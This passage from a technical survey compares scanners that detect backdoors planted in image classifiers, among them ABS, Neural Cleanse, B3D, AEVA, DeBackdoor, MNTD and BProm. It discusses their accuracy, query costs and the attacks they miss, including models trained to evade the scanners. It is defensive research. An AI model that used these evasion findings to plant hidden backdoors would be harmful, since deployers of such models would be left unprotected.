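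The paper calls all these percentages detection rates, but they measure different things. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of models in which it flagged the true target label, averaged over five runs. The ABS figures are average REASR scores, so a model whose rebuilt trigger works on 90% of images contributes 90%, whether or not ABS would have flagged it. Even a clean model would count as 80% detected if an antler trigger worked on 80% of images. This doesn't necessarily favour ABS, because a threshold of 88% would catch every model that scored 90%. But the published averages don't show how many models passed that threshold.

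The size of the triggers favours ABS over Neural Cleanse. Most covered about 6% of the image, the limit that Liu and colleagues had set for ABS's search. In their tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor with a trigger of up to 4%, only 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. Neural Cleanse would therefore have done much better if the triggers had been smaller. Liu and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the original paper on Neural Cleanse, but Neural Cleanse's developers had detected triggers covering up to about 19% of traffic-sign images.

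The researchers tried to improve Neural Cleanse's results with one image per class by adding altered copies of the ten images. On the NiN networks, this raised its detection of patches and faint patterns from 40% to 60%, but the share of clean models it correctly passed fell from 85% to 40%. The starting detection rate of 40% also conflicts with the 22% in the main comparison, although the settings appear to be the same. The exact percentages for Neural Cleanse therefore deserve little weight, even if its weakness with very few images is plausible.

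ABS's speed advantage over Neural Cleanse depends mainly on the number of classes, because Neural Cleanse searches each class separately. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, ABS was 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. On GTSRB, with 43 classes, it was 32 to 68 times as fast on the networks in the table. On VGG-Face, with 2,622 classes, ABS took about five hours, while Neural Cleanse hadn't finished after 96 hours.

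These times may not include ABS's comparison with 100 random neurons. Adding it would raise ABS's total on the first network in the table from 115 to about 915 seconds, compared with 330 for Neural Cleanse. By the same estimate, ABS would be slower than Neural Cleanse on all four CIFAR-10 networks but at least four times as fast on the three traffic-sign networks.

### When the size limit is too low

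Liu and colleagues also varied the trigger's size and ABS's size limit on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the REASR for backdoored models.

| ABS's limit | 2% trigger | 4% trigger | 6% trigger | 10% trigger | 14% trigger | 19% trigger | 25% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 23% | 13% | 15% | 25% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 58% | 40% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 75% |
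| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A size limit slightly below the trigger's real size can still work, presumably because part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. With a 2% limit, ABS found a fully effective pattern for a 4% trigger, but for a 6% trigger the score dropped to 8%, which would look normal for a clean model. A limit equal to the trigger's size isn't always enough. When both were 14%, the score was 85%, just below the released program's threshold.

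A user can reduce this risk by repeating the scan with higher limits. The experiment included only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how many false alarms this would cause. On clean models from the IARPA programme, the highest limit produced hundreds of false alarms, which suggests that the problem can be severe.

### Reconstructed images and downloaded models

ABS normally needs at least one image per class, but Liu and colleagues also tried it without any. They generated an image for each class by adjusting the pixels until the network gave that class a high score. They ran ABS on the 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 models with the NiN design using these images, and the REASR fell below 80% for three of the models.

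The researchers attribute the drop to how they made the images. A reconstructed image of a truck has a much higher score for "truck" than a real photograph does, and the rebuilt trigger sometimes can't overcome that score. They caution that the experiment doesn't show that ABS works without samples in general, since it covers only one dataset and one network design.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public repository without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Half estimated a person's age group and half classified gender. For one age model, ABS built a patch that made the model assign 88% of 1,000 test images to the 25–32 group. The next highest score among the age models was 57%, and the median was 26%. The model's accuracy was also 71.2%, compared with an average of 75.3% for the others. They call the model suspicious, "or at least faulty".

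One gender model scored 86%, but others scored 83% and 80%, so it hardly stood out. High scores also mean less in a two-class model, because if half the test images show women, the model could label about half of them "female" even if the patch does nothing. Nobody established whether either model had a planted backdoor, so the test can't count as a success or a false alarm.

### Backdoors that work only on some classes

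ABS assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. To test ABS when this assumption fails, Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers, each of which made the network classify images of one class as the next class. They gave ABS five additional images per class, because a trigger for horses can only be tested on horses. ABS rebuilt working triggers for nine of the ten backdoors, each with a REASR of 100%. It missed the backdoor that turned horses into ships, for which the REASR was 17%.

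ABS also gave the deer class a score of 100% in the clean comparison network, again with a pattern that looked like antlers. A patch that has to work on only one class is easier to find by accident. Flagging a model whenever any class reaches 100% would therefore have caught the backdoored network but also flagged a clean one.

ABS did worse in a larger test reported in *FreeEagle* (2023). With its threshold set to flag about 5% of clean models, ABS detected between 13% and 56% of label-specific backdoors, depending on the dataset and on whether the trigger was a patch, a blended image or a filter.

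A backdoor can also have a different target for every source class. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested ABS on such "all-to-all" backdoors, using equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. ABS averaged 30.4% accuracy, whereas passing every model as clean would have given 50%. Even if ABS missed every backdoor, it must have flagged at least 39% of the clean models to score that low. ABS looks for a neuron that raises the same label for every image, which an all-to-all backdoor doesn't need. That explains the misses but not the many false alarms, which may be due to unsuitable settings.

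### One neuron or many

ABS also assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to expose the backdoor. Liu and colleagues say this held for every backdoored model they studied but may fail for more sophisticated attacks. ABS could stimulate groups of neurons instead, but a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Qiu and colleagues found that the assumption can fail even for a plain patch. They ran the released ABS program on VGG16 and ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with a trigger covering 3.5% of the image. When they poisoned 11% or 1.5% of the training data, the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the REASR scores were close to those of clean models and below the detection threshold. ABS did detect the backdoors when 50% of the data was poisoned, which is far more than an attacker normally needs.

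Their explanation is that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, whereas lighter poisoning spreads it across many. They didn't test this directly, and the program's settings could also be the cause. According to *BadBone* (2026), the ABS developers acknowledge that the current version works only on CIFAR-10. That limitation might explain why ABS missed backdoors on traffic signs, but it doesn't explain the misses on CIFAR-10.

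ABS did much better on patches in another test. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) gave ABS ten images per class and used it to scan 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with BadNets patches and 20 clean models. ABS detected 18 of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. So a plain patch often leaves a neuron that ABS can find, but a user can't tell in advance whether a particular model has one.

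In convolutional layers, each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) report in *AGNES* that the released ABS program sets the entire map to the same value instead of changing a single neuron. This could help it find a backdoor that several neurons in one map share. But Dhonthi and colleagues argue that no real image would activate a whole map so strongly, and that such a large change can exaggerate the map's influence on the output. Ordinary features may then take up some of the ten candidate places.

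Examining more candidates can compensate for some of these problems. Liu and colleagues trained models specifically to evade ABS, but ABS detected all of them once the researchers increased the number of candidates from 10 to 40.

### Newer triggers

Many later attacks use triggers that change the whole image or differ from one image to the next. *BEAGLE* (2023), co-written by several members of the original ABS team, contains one of the most detailed tests of ABS on such triggers. The researchers trained 30 backdoored and 30 clean CIFAR-10 models for each attack and used the 88% threshold.

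| Attack | Trigger | Backdoors missed, of 30 | Average REASR, backdoored | Average REASR, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | A second image mixed into the picture | 9 | 78% | 29% |
| Dynamic | A patch with varying pattern and position | 9 | 79% | 55% |
| Reflection | A faint reflection of another scene | 20 | 52% | 56% |
| DFST | A change of visual style | 24 | 53% | 30% |
| WaNet | A slight warping | 25 | 42% | 20% |
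| Invisible | A change too faint to notice | 29 | 31% | 18% |
| SIG | A faint wave pattern | 29 | 47% | 55% |

ABS wrongly flagged at most one of the 30 clean models in each test, so a flag was strong evidence of a backdoor, but passing the scan was very little evidence that a model was clean. A lower threshold might have caught more of the WaNet models, which on average scored twice as high as the clean ones. It wouldn't have helped with SIG or Reflection, where the clean models scored higher on average than the backdoored ones.

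Other researchers found the same weakness, to varying degrees. In tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues, ABS detected 11 of 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with WaNet, but only three of 20 backdoored with an input-aware attack, in which a separate network creates a new trigger for each image. It also missed seven of 20 models with filter triggers, which it has a dedicated search for. In tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, its accuracy on backdoors with a single target label averaged 63.1% across eight attacks, compared with 50% for guessing.

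Popovic and colleagues report that ABS detected 31% of backdoors whose trigger occurs naturally in photographs, and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models. In this attack, the network misclassifies a ram only when the ram stands in a green meadow. ABS has one search for small patches and another for filters, so neither fits a meadow trigger.

The tests in *FreeEagle* also reversed the original ranking of ABS and Neural Cleanse on plain universal patches. ABS detected 37% to 71% of them, depending on the dataset, while Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100%. The researchers had chosen ABS's threshold for each kind of backdoor using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored, so a poor threshold is unlikely to explain the result.

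One experiment suggests that many misses on newer triggers come from the way ABS describes a trigger, not from a lack of compromised neurons. *BEAGLE* studied five other models backdoored with the same attack and used the results to adapt ABS's trigger search. On the seven attacks in the table, missed backdoors fell from 145 to 19 out of 210, while false alarms rose from four to seven. A buyer with a single unknown model can't make this adjustment, because it requires examples of the attack.

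## Scanning a model through queries alone

A hospital that rents a classifier from an online service can't run Neural Cleanse, TABOR or ABS, because it can only send images and read the answers. A scanner with only this access has to work out from the answers which changes to an image would make the classifier more likely to choose a given label.

Scanners that can only query a model work in two main ways. Some search for a trigger, using estimated gradients or trial and error. Others are first trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart by their outputs, and may then need only ten queries to classify a new model.

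### Estimating a gradient

A scanner can estimate a gradient without the weights by changing all the input values at once, at random, and measuring how the loss changes. Suppose the loss near the current image is 5 − 2a + b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. The true gradient is then −2 for a and +1 for b. Without access to this formula, the scanner can query the model with the image, shift each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, and query again. Dividing the change in loss by each pixel's shift gives a rough estimate of the gradient for that pixel.

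| Shift in a | Shift in b | Change in loss | Estimate for a | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −3 | +3 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −3 | +3 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | −2 | +1 |

The first query alone gives the wrong sign for b, but the average of all four is exactly right. With two pixels, this takes no fewer queries than changing one pixel at a time, but with thousands of values it can take far fewer.

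A gradient estimated from queries is noisy. For 3,072 colour values and 50 random changes, the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is typically about 83 degrees, and at 90 degrees the search would make no progress. The search still works because the errors point in different directions at each step and partly cancel out, but it needs many steps.

### B3D: a trigger search with class scores

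B3D takes over Neural Cleanse's search, including the penalty on mask size, and replaces the exact gradients with estimates. For the pattern Δ, Dong and colleagues use

gradient ≈ (1 / kσ) · Σ L(Δ + σε_j) · ε_j

Here L is the loss, ε_j is the j-th random direction, σ = 0.1 sets the size of the change and k = 50 is the number of directions. The formula uses the loss itself instead of the change in loss, which gives the same result on average but with more noise. A squashing function keeps the pattern's values between 0 and 1.

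The mask needs a different method because each pixel is either covered or not. B3D gives every pixel a probability of being covered and draws 50 random masks from these probabilities. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 3.0 for the 25 masks that cover it and 3.4 for the 25 that don't. Covering the pixel seems to lower the loss, so B3D raises its probability.

Each step takes 100 evaluations of the loss, compared with 4,096 for changing every mask and pattern value of a 32-by-32 image in turn. Each evaluation runs on a batch of images, so with a batch of 32, one step takes 3,200 queries. Running 1,000 steps for each of ten classes would take 32 million queries, or almost four days at 100 queries per second. Dong and colleagues run the search until it converges and don't report the total number of queries.

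"Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data" tests B3D against Neural Cleanse and an unofficial version of TABOR on several hundred models. After the search, it applies the usual outlier test to the mask sizes and also flags any class whose mask is less than a quarter of the median size. The last column gives the number of clean models each scanner wrongly flagged, in the order Neural Cleanse, TABOR, B3D.

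| Dataset | Models | Neural Cleanse, accuracy | TABOR, accuracy | B3D, accuracy | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 95.0% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 8, 4 and 2 of 50 |
| GTSRB | 172 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0, 0 and 0 of 43 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 200 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 2, 1 and 0 of 50 |

B3D did as well as the scanners with exact gradients and raised fewer false alarms, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its mask. Neural Cleanse can get a small mask size by tinting a large area faintly, whereas B3D's random masks push each pixel towards fully covered or fully clear. The results also give a better estimate of TABOR's false-alarm rate than its own paper, which tested five clean models. TABOR wrongly flagged 6 of 193 clean models, or about 3%, when 50 further models with another network design are included.

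The test conditions favoured all three scanners because the triggers covered less than 1% of the image and the scanners had 10,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 12,630 for traffic signs. B3D was much better at flagging backdoored models than at identifying the target label. In 33 of the 43 traffic-sign models with a one-pixel trigger, it flagged other labels as well as the true target. Some of these extra labels may be real side effects of the poisoning, since Dong and colleagues confirmed a second working backdoor in one CIFAR-10 model.

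### DeBackdoor: trial and error within a family of triggers

DeBackdoor also reads class scores but doesn't estimate gradients. The user first chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, blended images or warps, which the program searches by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes a small random change, for instance to a patch's position, shape or one of its pixels. If the new trigger works better, the program keeps it. It also keeps some worse triggers, often at first and rarely towards the end, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger that no small change improves.

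The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search because most small changes don't alter any label. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version:

smoothed success rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

For each stamped image, δ is the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose a change to the trigger raises the target's score on one image from 0.30 to 0.35 and lowers the highest other score from 0.60 to 0.55. The predicted label stays the same, so the ordinary success rate doesn't change. But δ rises from −0.3 to −0.2, and with λ = 10 the image's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.12.

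Popovic and colleagues recommend λ = 0.6. If the scores are probabilities, that value would keep every result between 35% and 65%, yet they report results from about 10% to 99.9%. Their program probably uses scores on a different scale, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code.

The search needs only 32 clean images, less than 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Over 10,000 steps, it makes 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for ten labels. On the researchers' own graphics processor, the search for a patch took about 66 seconds per label on CIFAR-10. Through an online service that answers 100 queries per second, searching all ten labels would take about nine hours.

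Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on four datasets against universal backdoors triggered by patches, blended images and filters. It detected 90% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset and trigger, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean models. It detected 74% to 100% of label-specific backdoors. On WaNet, the warping attack, DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1.00, while AEVA did little better than chance and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits.

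Much of this advantage comes from knowing what to look for. For WaNet, Popovic and colleagues searched over the attack's own settings, using grid sizes from the original WaNet paper. They compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software because it scans for known kinds of threat and can miss a new one until someone adds a suitable template. The templates can also detect some attacks they weren't designed for. The patch search detected two newer attacks, one of which generates a different patch for each image, and a fixed noise pattern worked on models whose real trigger varied from image to image. The researchers explain that poisoning often leaves simpler triggers in the model as a by-product.

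DeBackdoor is less reliable when the trigger family allows large changes. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, some trigger patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit. A patch that large can turn one digit into another even in a clean model, and DeBackdoor's AUC fell to 0.9. Whenever it identified the wrong target label, that label was 8, presumably because a few extra strokes turn many digits into an 8.

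### AEVA: using labels only

When a service returns only labels, AEVA uses images at the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change can flip the model's answer. It makes these images by blending an ordinary image with a clean image of the candidate label, adjusting the proportions until the blend reaches the boundary.

The program then tries 200 small random changes. It scores each change +1 if the model returns the candidate label and −1 if it doesn't, then subtracts the average score to reduce noise. It multiplies each result by its change and averages the products to estimate the gradient. In the two-pixel example, raising a and lowering b both lower the loss, but a has twice the effect. The same four shifts would score +1, +1, −1 and −1, because the effect of a always outweighs that of b. The estimate would be right about a but show no effect for b. Recovering the weaker effect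 takes many changes of varying sizes.

For each image, AEVA looks for the smallest set of additions to the pixel values that produces the candidate label, instead of searching for a mask and a pattern. Guo and colleagues, who developed AEVA, found that a backdoor tends to concentrate these additions in a few pixels.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which computes a label's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. Poisoned images differ in everything except the trigger, so as their number grows, training puts nearly all of the target label's weight on the trigger's pixels. Changing those pixels then raises the score more than changing any others by the same amount. Each pixel would account for about 6% of the total change if it were spread evenly over a 4-by-4 trigger, compared with 0.1% if it were spread evenly over a 32-by-32 image. Guo and colleagues prove versions of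 this result for linear models and for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similar training examples, but they rely on experiments for deep networks.

They call the largest value in each image's map of additions its adversarial peak. In one CIFAR-10 network, they computed 1,000 maps each for the backdoored label and for clean labels. About 47% of the backdoored label's peaks were no higher than the highest clean peak, so a single image would miss the backdoor almost half the time. The solution is to take the highest peak from several images. If the peaks are independent, the chance that all of them stay in the clean range is

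P(all k peaks in the clean range) = 0.47^k

For k = 6, this is about 1%. But the highest peak also rises for clean labels as the number of images grows. If 1,000 clean peaks set the limit, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of 360 new clean peaks will exceed it. AEVA uses the outlier test rather than a fixed limit. For each candidate label, it takes the highest peak from each other class's images and adds these peaks together, then applies the test to the labels' totals. The test's threshold is 4 instead of the usual 2. The researchers chose it using a separate set of clean and backdoored models, which an ordinary buyer wouldn't have.

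Guo and colleagues tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean models on each of three datasets, with 40 images per class. They counted a backdoored model as detected only if AEVA flagged the right label and no other.

| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored models judged correctly | Clean models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 96.7% | 99.2% |

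The number of queries grows with the square of the number of classes, because AEVA tests images of every class against every label. One gradient estimate for each image takes 720,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 318 million on Tiny-ImageNet, not counting repeated steps or the search for the boundary. Using images from fewer classes reduces the number of queries. On Tiny-ImageNet, AEVA still detected most backdoors with images from eight of the 200 classes.

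Large triggers weaken the peak because they spread the additions over more pixels. AEVA's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet stayed above 70% only for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, about 5% of the image. Several triggers for the same label have a similar effect. With three of them, accuracy fell to 48.3%, but adding up the five largest values in each map instead of using only the largest raised it to 88.3%.

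They regard faint triggers that cover the whole image as impractical, because such backdoors make the model unstable. In a CIFAR-10 test with a full-image pattern at 10% strength, weak random noise changed the model's answer on 67.8% of clean images, compared with 0.2% for a clean model. This suggests that anyone with query access could add weak noise to clean images as a very quick extra check, though it may not work for other invisible triggers, such as warps.

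### What the missing gradient costs

The published comparisons suggest that the main drawback of scanning without gradients is the number of queries required, rather than lower accuracy. For patch backdoors, AEVA had a lower AUC than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 (0.930 against 0.976) but a higher one on Tiny-ImageNet (0.988 against 0.956). DL-TND, a stronger gradient-based scanner, had an AUC of at least 0.99 in every test by Guo and colleagues, so better access to the model still helped.

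DeBackdoor outperformed several scanners that use the weights, including ABS and Neural Cleanse. Popovic and colleagues attribute this to the other scanners' narrow assumptions, such as that a backdoor depends on a few neurons. A buyer who has the weights could still use them to run a gradient search over the same families of triggers, which would probably take far fewer steps than DeBackdoor's search.

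The user of an online service also can't retrain a model after a warning, so Dong and colleagues propose filtering the model's inputs instead. The filter stamps the recovered trigger on each incoming image and compares the model's outputs before and after. Stamping changes the output greatly for an ordinary image but very little for one that already contains the attacker's trigger. With the triggers B3D recovered, the filter separated the two kinds of image with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.996.

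Some recent query-only work checks individual inputs instead of judging whether the model is backdoored. TRIM, from *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), looks for suspicious regions in each incoming image and repairs them, without needing clean samples. Input filters are a poor substitute for a scan, though. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the TeCo filter, which had an AUC of 0.81 on a backdoored model but 0.45 on a clean one. A filter that assumes the model is backdoored may reject many legitimate images when the model is clean, so they recommend scanning the model first.

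### Learning from shadow models

A defender who can train clean and backdoored shadow models can avoid the long search by finding a few test images on which the two kinds of model give different outputs. The defender does the computationally heavy work only once, on models they own and can compute gradients for. After that, they only need to run the test images through the suspect model.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues start with up to ten images of random noise. They run the images through the shadow models, join each model's class scores into one list, and train a simple classifier on these lists to tell clean from backdoored models. At each training step, they adjust both the classifier and the pixels of the images. The finished images look like abstract patterns, and the researchers think each one combines features of many possible triggers.

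They trained 1,000 to 2,000 networks for each dataset and network design, and used 800 to 1,000 of them to fit the patterns. On the remaining networks, the AUC was 1.00 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two designs on traffic signs, and up to 0.94 for Tiny-ImageNet. All the backdoors were label-specific, a kind that many trigger searches miss. Checking one traffic-sign model took 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for a simplified Neural Cleanse that tried every pair of classes. That comparison excludes the time spent training the shadow models.

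Training the shadow models takes a labelled dataset for the same task, so the claim in *Universal Litmus Patterns* that the method needs no clean data is true only of the final scan. Scanning digit models hardly requires optimised patterns, since a single image of random noise gave an AUC of 0.94 on MNIST, but random noise did much worse on the other datasets.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, use the same basic design but try to cover a wider range of attacks. Their scanner, MNTD, trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. Each backdoored model gets a random mask, pattern, transparency, target label and share of poisoned data, a method the researchers call jumbo learning. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model, so a small dataset is enough to train them. With 2% of the original training data, the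 CIFAR-10 shadow models classified 39% of images correctly, while the models under test reached 61%.

With ten queries per model, MNTD had an AUC of 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10, and above 0.99 for both on MNIST. Outside image recognition, its AUC was above 0.99 on spoken commands and 0.89 on film reviews. Xu and colleagues also trained the scanner on clean shadow models only, so that it would flag anything unusual. The results ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance, which suggests that including backdoored shadow models in the training matters.

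### BProm: giving the model a new task

BProm needs only about 20 shadow models because it measures how easily a model can be adapted to a different task, which is a more general property than its response to a few patterns. For example, if the suspect model classifies CIFAR-10 images, the scanner takes photographs from another dataset, STL-10, shrinks them and surrounds each with the same coloured frame. Keeping the model's weights fixed, it then adjusts the frame, called a visual prompt, until the model classifies the photographs as well as possible.

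Huang and colleagues argue that a backdoor makes this harder. In a clean model, each class borders only some of the others, but a backdoor's trigger provides a short path from every class to the target label, so the target borders all of them. This distorted layout fits the new task badly. In their tests, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 53% to 40% as the poisoned share of a CIFAR-10 model's training data rose from 5% to 20%.

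BProm uses a trained classifier, rather than this accuracy alone, to reach its final verdict. To build the classifier, it trains ten clean and ten backdoored shadow models, learns a frame for each and collects their class scores on a set of framed photographs. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from these scores. For the suspect model, BProm must find the frame by gradient-free search, so it needs many more queries than MNTD, though Huang and colleagues don't report how many. Training the classifier and 20 shadow models of one common design took 4.8 hours.

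The table compares what the six scanners need. The query counts for B3D and AEVA are for one search step, and both methods take many steps.

| Scanner | Output it reads | Clean images in the main tests | Shadow models | Queries to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Class scores | 500 to 12,630 | None | 100 per image and label, each step |
| DeBackdoor | Class scores | 32 | None | 320,000 per label |
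| AEVA | Labels | 40 per class | None | 200 per image and label, each step |
| Litmus patterns | Class scores | None for the scan itself | 800 to 1,000 | Up to 10 |
| MNTD | Class scores | 2% of the training data | 4,096 | 10 |
| BProm | Class scores | 10% of the test set, plus a second dataset | 20 | Not reported |

When its shadow models were backdoored only with BadNets patches, BProm had an AUC of 1.00 on all eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10 and averaged 0.98 on traffic signs. Each result comes from 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, however, the AUC fell from 1.00 when 20% of the training data was poisoned to 0.93 at 10% and 0.61 at 5%, although the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. The BProm paper reports perfect detection of BadNets patches at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, but doesn't explain why blended triggers were harder to detect at low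 rates.

### Dependence on known attacks

A scanner that learns from examples may recognise only attacks like those examples. Kolouri and colleagues tested their patterns on triggers absent from the shadow models, which rules out simple memorisation, but these triggers were the same size as the training ones and came from the same collection of small patches. When the researchers trained the patterns on 7-by-7 triggers and tested them on 5-by-5 ones, the AUC was 0.83. It was 0.80 when they swapped the sizes.

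Xu and colleagues reply that jumbo learning covers a broad range of attacks, and that a defender can add a new kind of trigger to the mix once someone discovers it. They also report high detection rates for attacks outside the mix, including direct changes to a model's weights. Huang and colleagues argue that BProm needs no knowledge of the attack, because every backdoor with a single target label distorts the classes in a similar way. BProm's success on attacks it wasn't trained on supports this. But it performs poorly on all-to-all backdoors, which have no single target class that borders every other class.

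Huang and colleagues also cite BProm's perfect score on CIFAR-10 as an advantage over MNTD's 0.92 and 0.955. Those two figures match the ones in the MNTD paper, which come from different and much less accurate models, so this isn't a direct comparison.

Backdoors are harder to detect when the attacker knows how the scanner works. Kolouri and colleagues gave an attacker full access to their patterns and classifier, and the attacker trained backdoored models that passed the test. They consider such access unlikely, and found that these models' outputs still differed from those of clean models, so a better classifier might have caught them. A version of MNTD chooses part of its classifier at random for each scan and retrains the rest, so the attacker can't prepare for it. Its AUC against an attacker who knew everything else was about 0.90.

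MNTD did less well on models that other people had built. DeBackdoor outperformed it in the Trojan Detection Challenge, which Popovic and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between MNTD's shadow models and the competition's models. They describe the competition's patch and blended attacks as starting from a clean model and adding penalties during training to keep the backdoored copy statistically similar to it. MNTD trains its shadow models on poisoned data without trying to make them resemble clean models.

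## Scanning a model with no clean samples

B3D, AEVA and DeBackdoor work without the weights but need clean images. A site that hosts models for download often has the weights of thousands of models, but few uploaders include test images. *FreeEagle* gives the example of a classifier for a rare disease, for which even substitute images are hard to collect.

A scanner with no clean samples can generate substitute images from the model, feed the model noise and look for an abnormal response, or examine the weights without running the model.

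### Substitute images and a trigger generator

DeepInspect starts by making its own images, a step known as model inversion. For each class t, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, adjust the pixels of an image x to minimise

c(x) = 1 − f_t(x) + (optional constraints on the image)

Here f_t(x) is the probability that the model assigns to class t. If the model gives an image a 20% probability of being a stop sign, the loss is 0.8, and it falls towards zero as that probability rises.

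DeepInspect then trains a second network, the generator G, which turns random noise z and a label t into a trigger. The program adds this trigger to a substitute image, so x_t = x + G(z, t), and trains the generator to reduce

L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − limit)

L_trigger is low when the suspect model assigns x_t to label t, and the last term penalises triggers above a chosen size. L_GAN comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The suspect model serves as the second network. Chen and colleagues don't explain how an ordinary classifier can do this without an output for "real". They choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the triggers work at least 95% of the time.

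DeepInspect uses one generator for all labels, so its running time grows more slowly with the number of classes than Neural Cleanse's. It was slower than Neural Cleanse on digits and traffic signs but 5.3 times as fast with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622. After generating the triggers, DeepInspect compares their sizes using an outlier test that measures spread only among the labels whose triggers are smaller than the median.

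Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored models, which scored between 3.15 and 6.91. The clean counterparts all scored below the threshold of 2. They also backdoored a digit classifier with a trigger that sends each image to a random label from a set. DeepInspect detected this backdoor when the set had three or five labels but missed it when the set had seven of the ten, when most labels were no longer normal. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and none of the later comparisons described below includes DeepInspect.

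The paper calls the method black-box because the user needs only the input size, the number of classes and the model's confidence scores. But the method minimises c(x) by gradient descent, and training the generator requires the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of x_t. As with TABOR, computing that gradient exactly requires the model's weights, and the paper describes no way to estimate it from queries. The AEVA paper therefore correctly objects that DeepInspect, as published, needs gradient access.

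### DF-TND: exciting neurons from random noise

A universal trigger should work on any picture, perhaps even on random noise. DF-TND, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, therefore starts from noise and searches for a mask M and a pattern that excite the neurons just before the final classification step:

maximise Σ w_i · r_i(x̂) − λ · ‖M‖₁

Here x̂ is the altered image and r_i(x̂) is the activation of neuron i. The search also adjusts the weights w_i, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that it can concentrate on the neurons that matter most. For any given activations, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the most active neuron. The search therefore tends to put most of the weight on one neuron, which is close to ABS's assumption that one neuron is enough to expose the backdoor.

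The search has no target label. DF-TND finds the label afterwards by measuring how much each class's logit g_k, its raw score, has risen on average over N starting images:

L_k = (1/N) · Σ [g_k(x̂) − g_k(x)]

In a backdoored model, the most excitable neurons should be those that respond to the trigger, so the target label's logit should rise far more than the other labels' logits. The scanner flags label k if L_k exceeds a threshold.

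On ten backdoored and ten clean models, DF-TND had an AUC of 0.99, whether it started from noise or real images. The AUC fell to 0.70 when the researchers weakened the backdoor by poisoning so little data that the attack worked only 30% of the time.

The tests in *FreeEagle* suggest that DF-TND's detection rate also depends on the network. With false alarms held to about 5%, DF-TND detected 76% of universal patch backdoors in a 50-layer network, 23% in a 22-layer one and none in the 16-layer network for CIFAR-10. *FreeEagle* attributes the difference to deeper networks allowing a better reconstruction of the input image.

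### MM-BD: the largest possible margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, drop the mask and the pattern altogether. For each class c, they search all possible images for the one on which the class wins by the widest margin:

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

The search starts from 30 random images, follows the gradient upwards and keeps the largest result. The image it finds needn't look like anything.

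The researchers expect the target label to have an unusually large margin because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, whereas birds or stop signs vary. Training overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others. A linear model shows the effect most clearly. Let w_s and w_t be the weights for the true class and the target, x a clean image and v the trigger, and suppose the model classifies every training image by a margin of at least τ:

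clean image: w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

image with trigger: w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

sum of the two: w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

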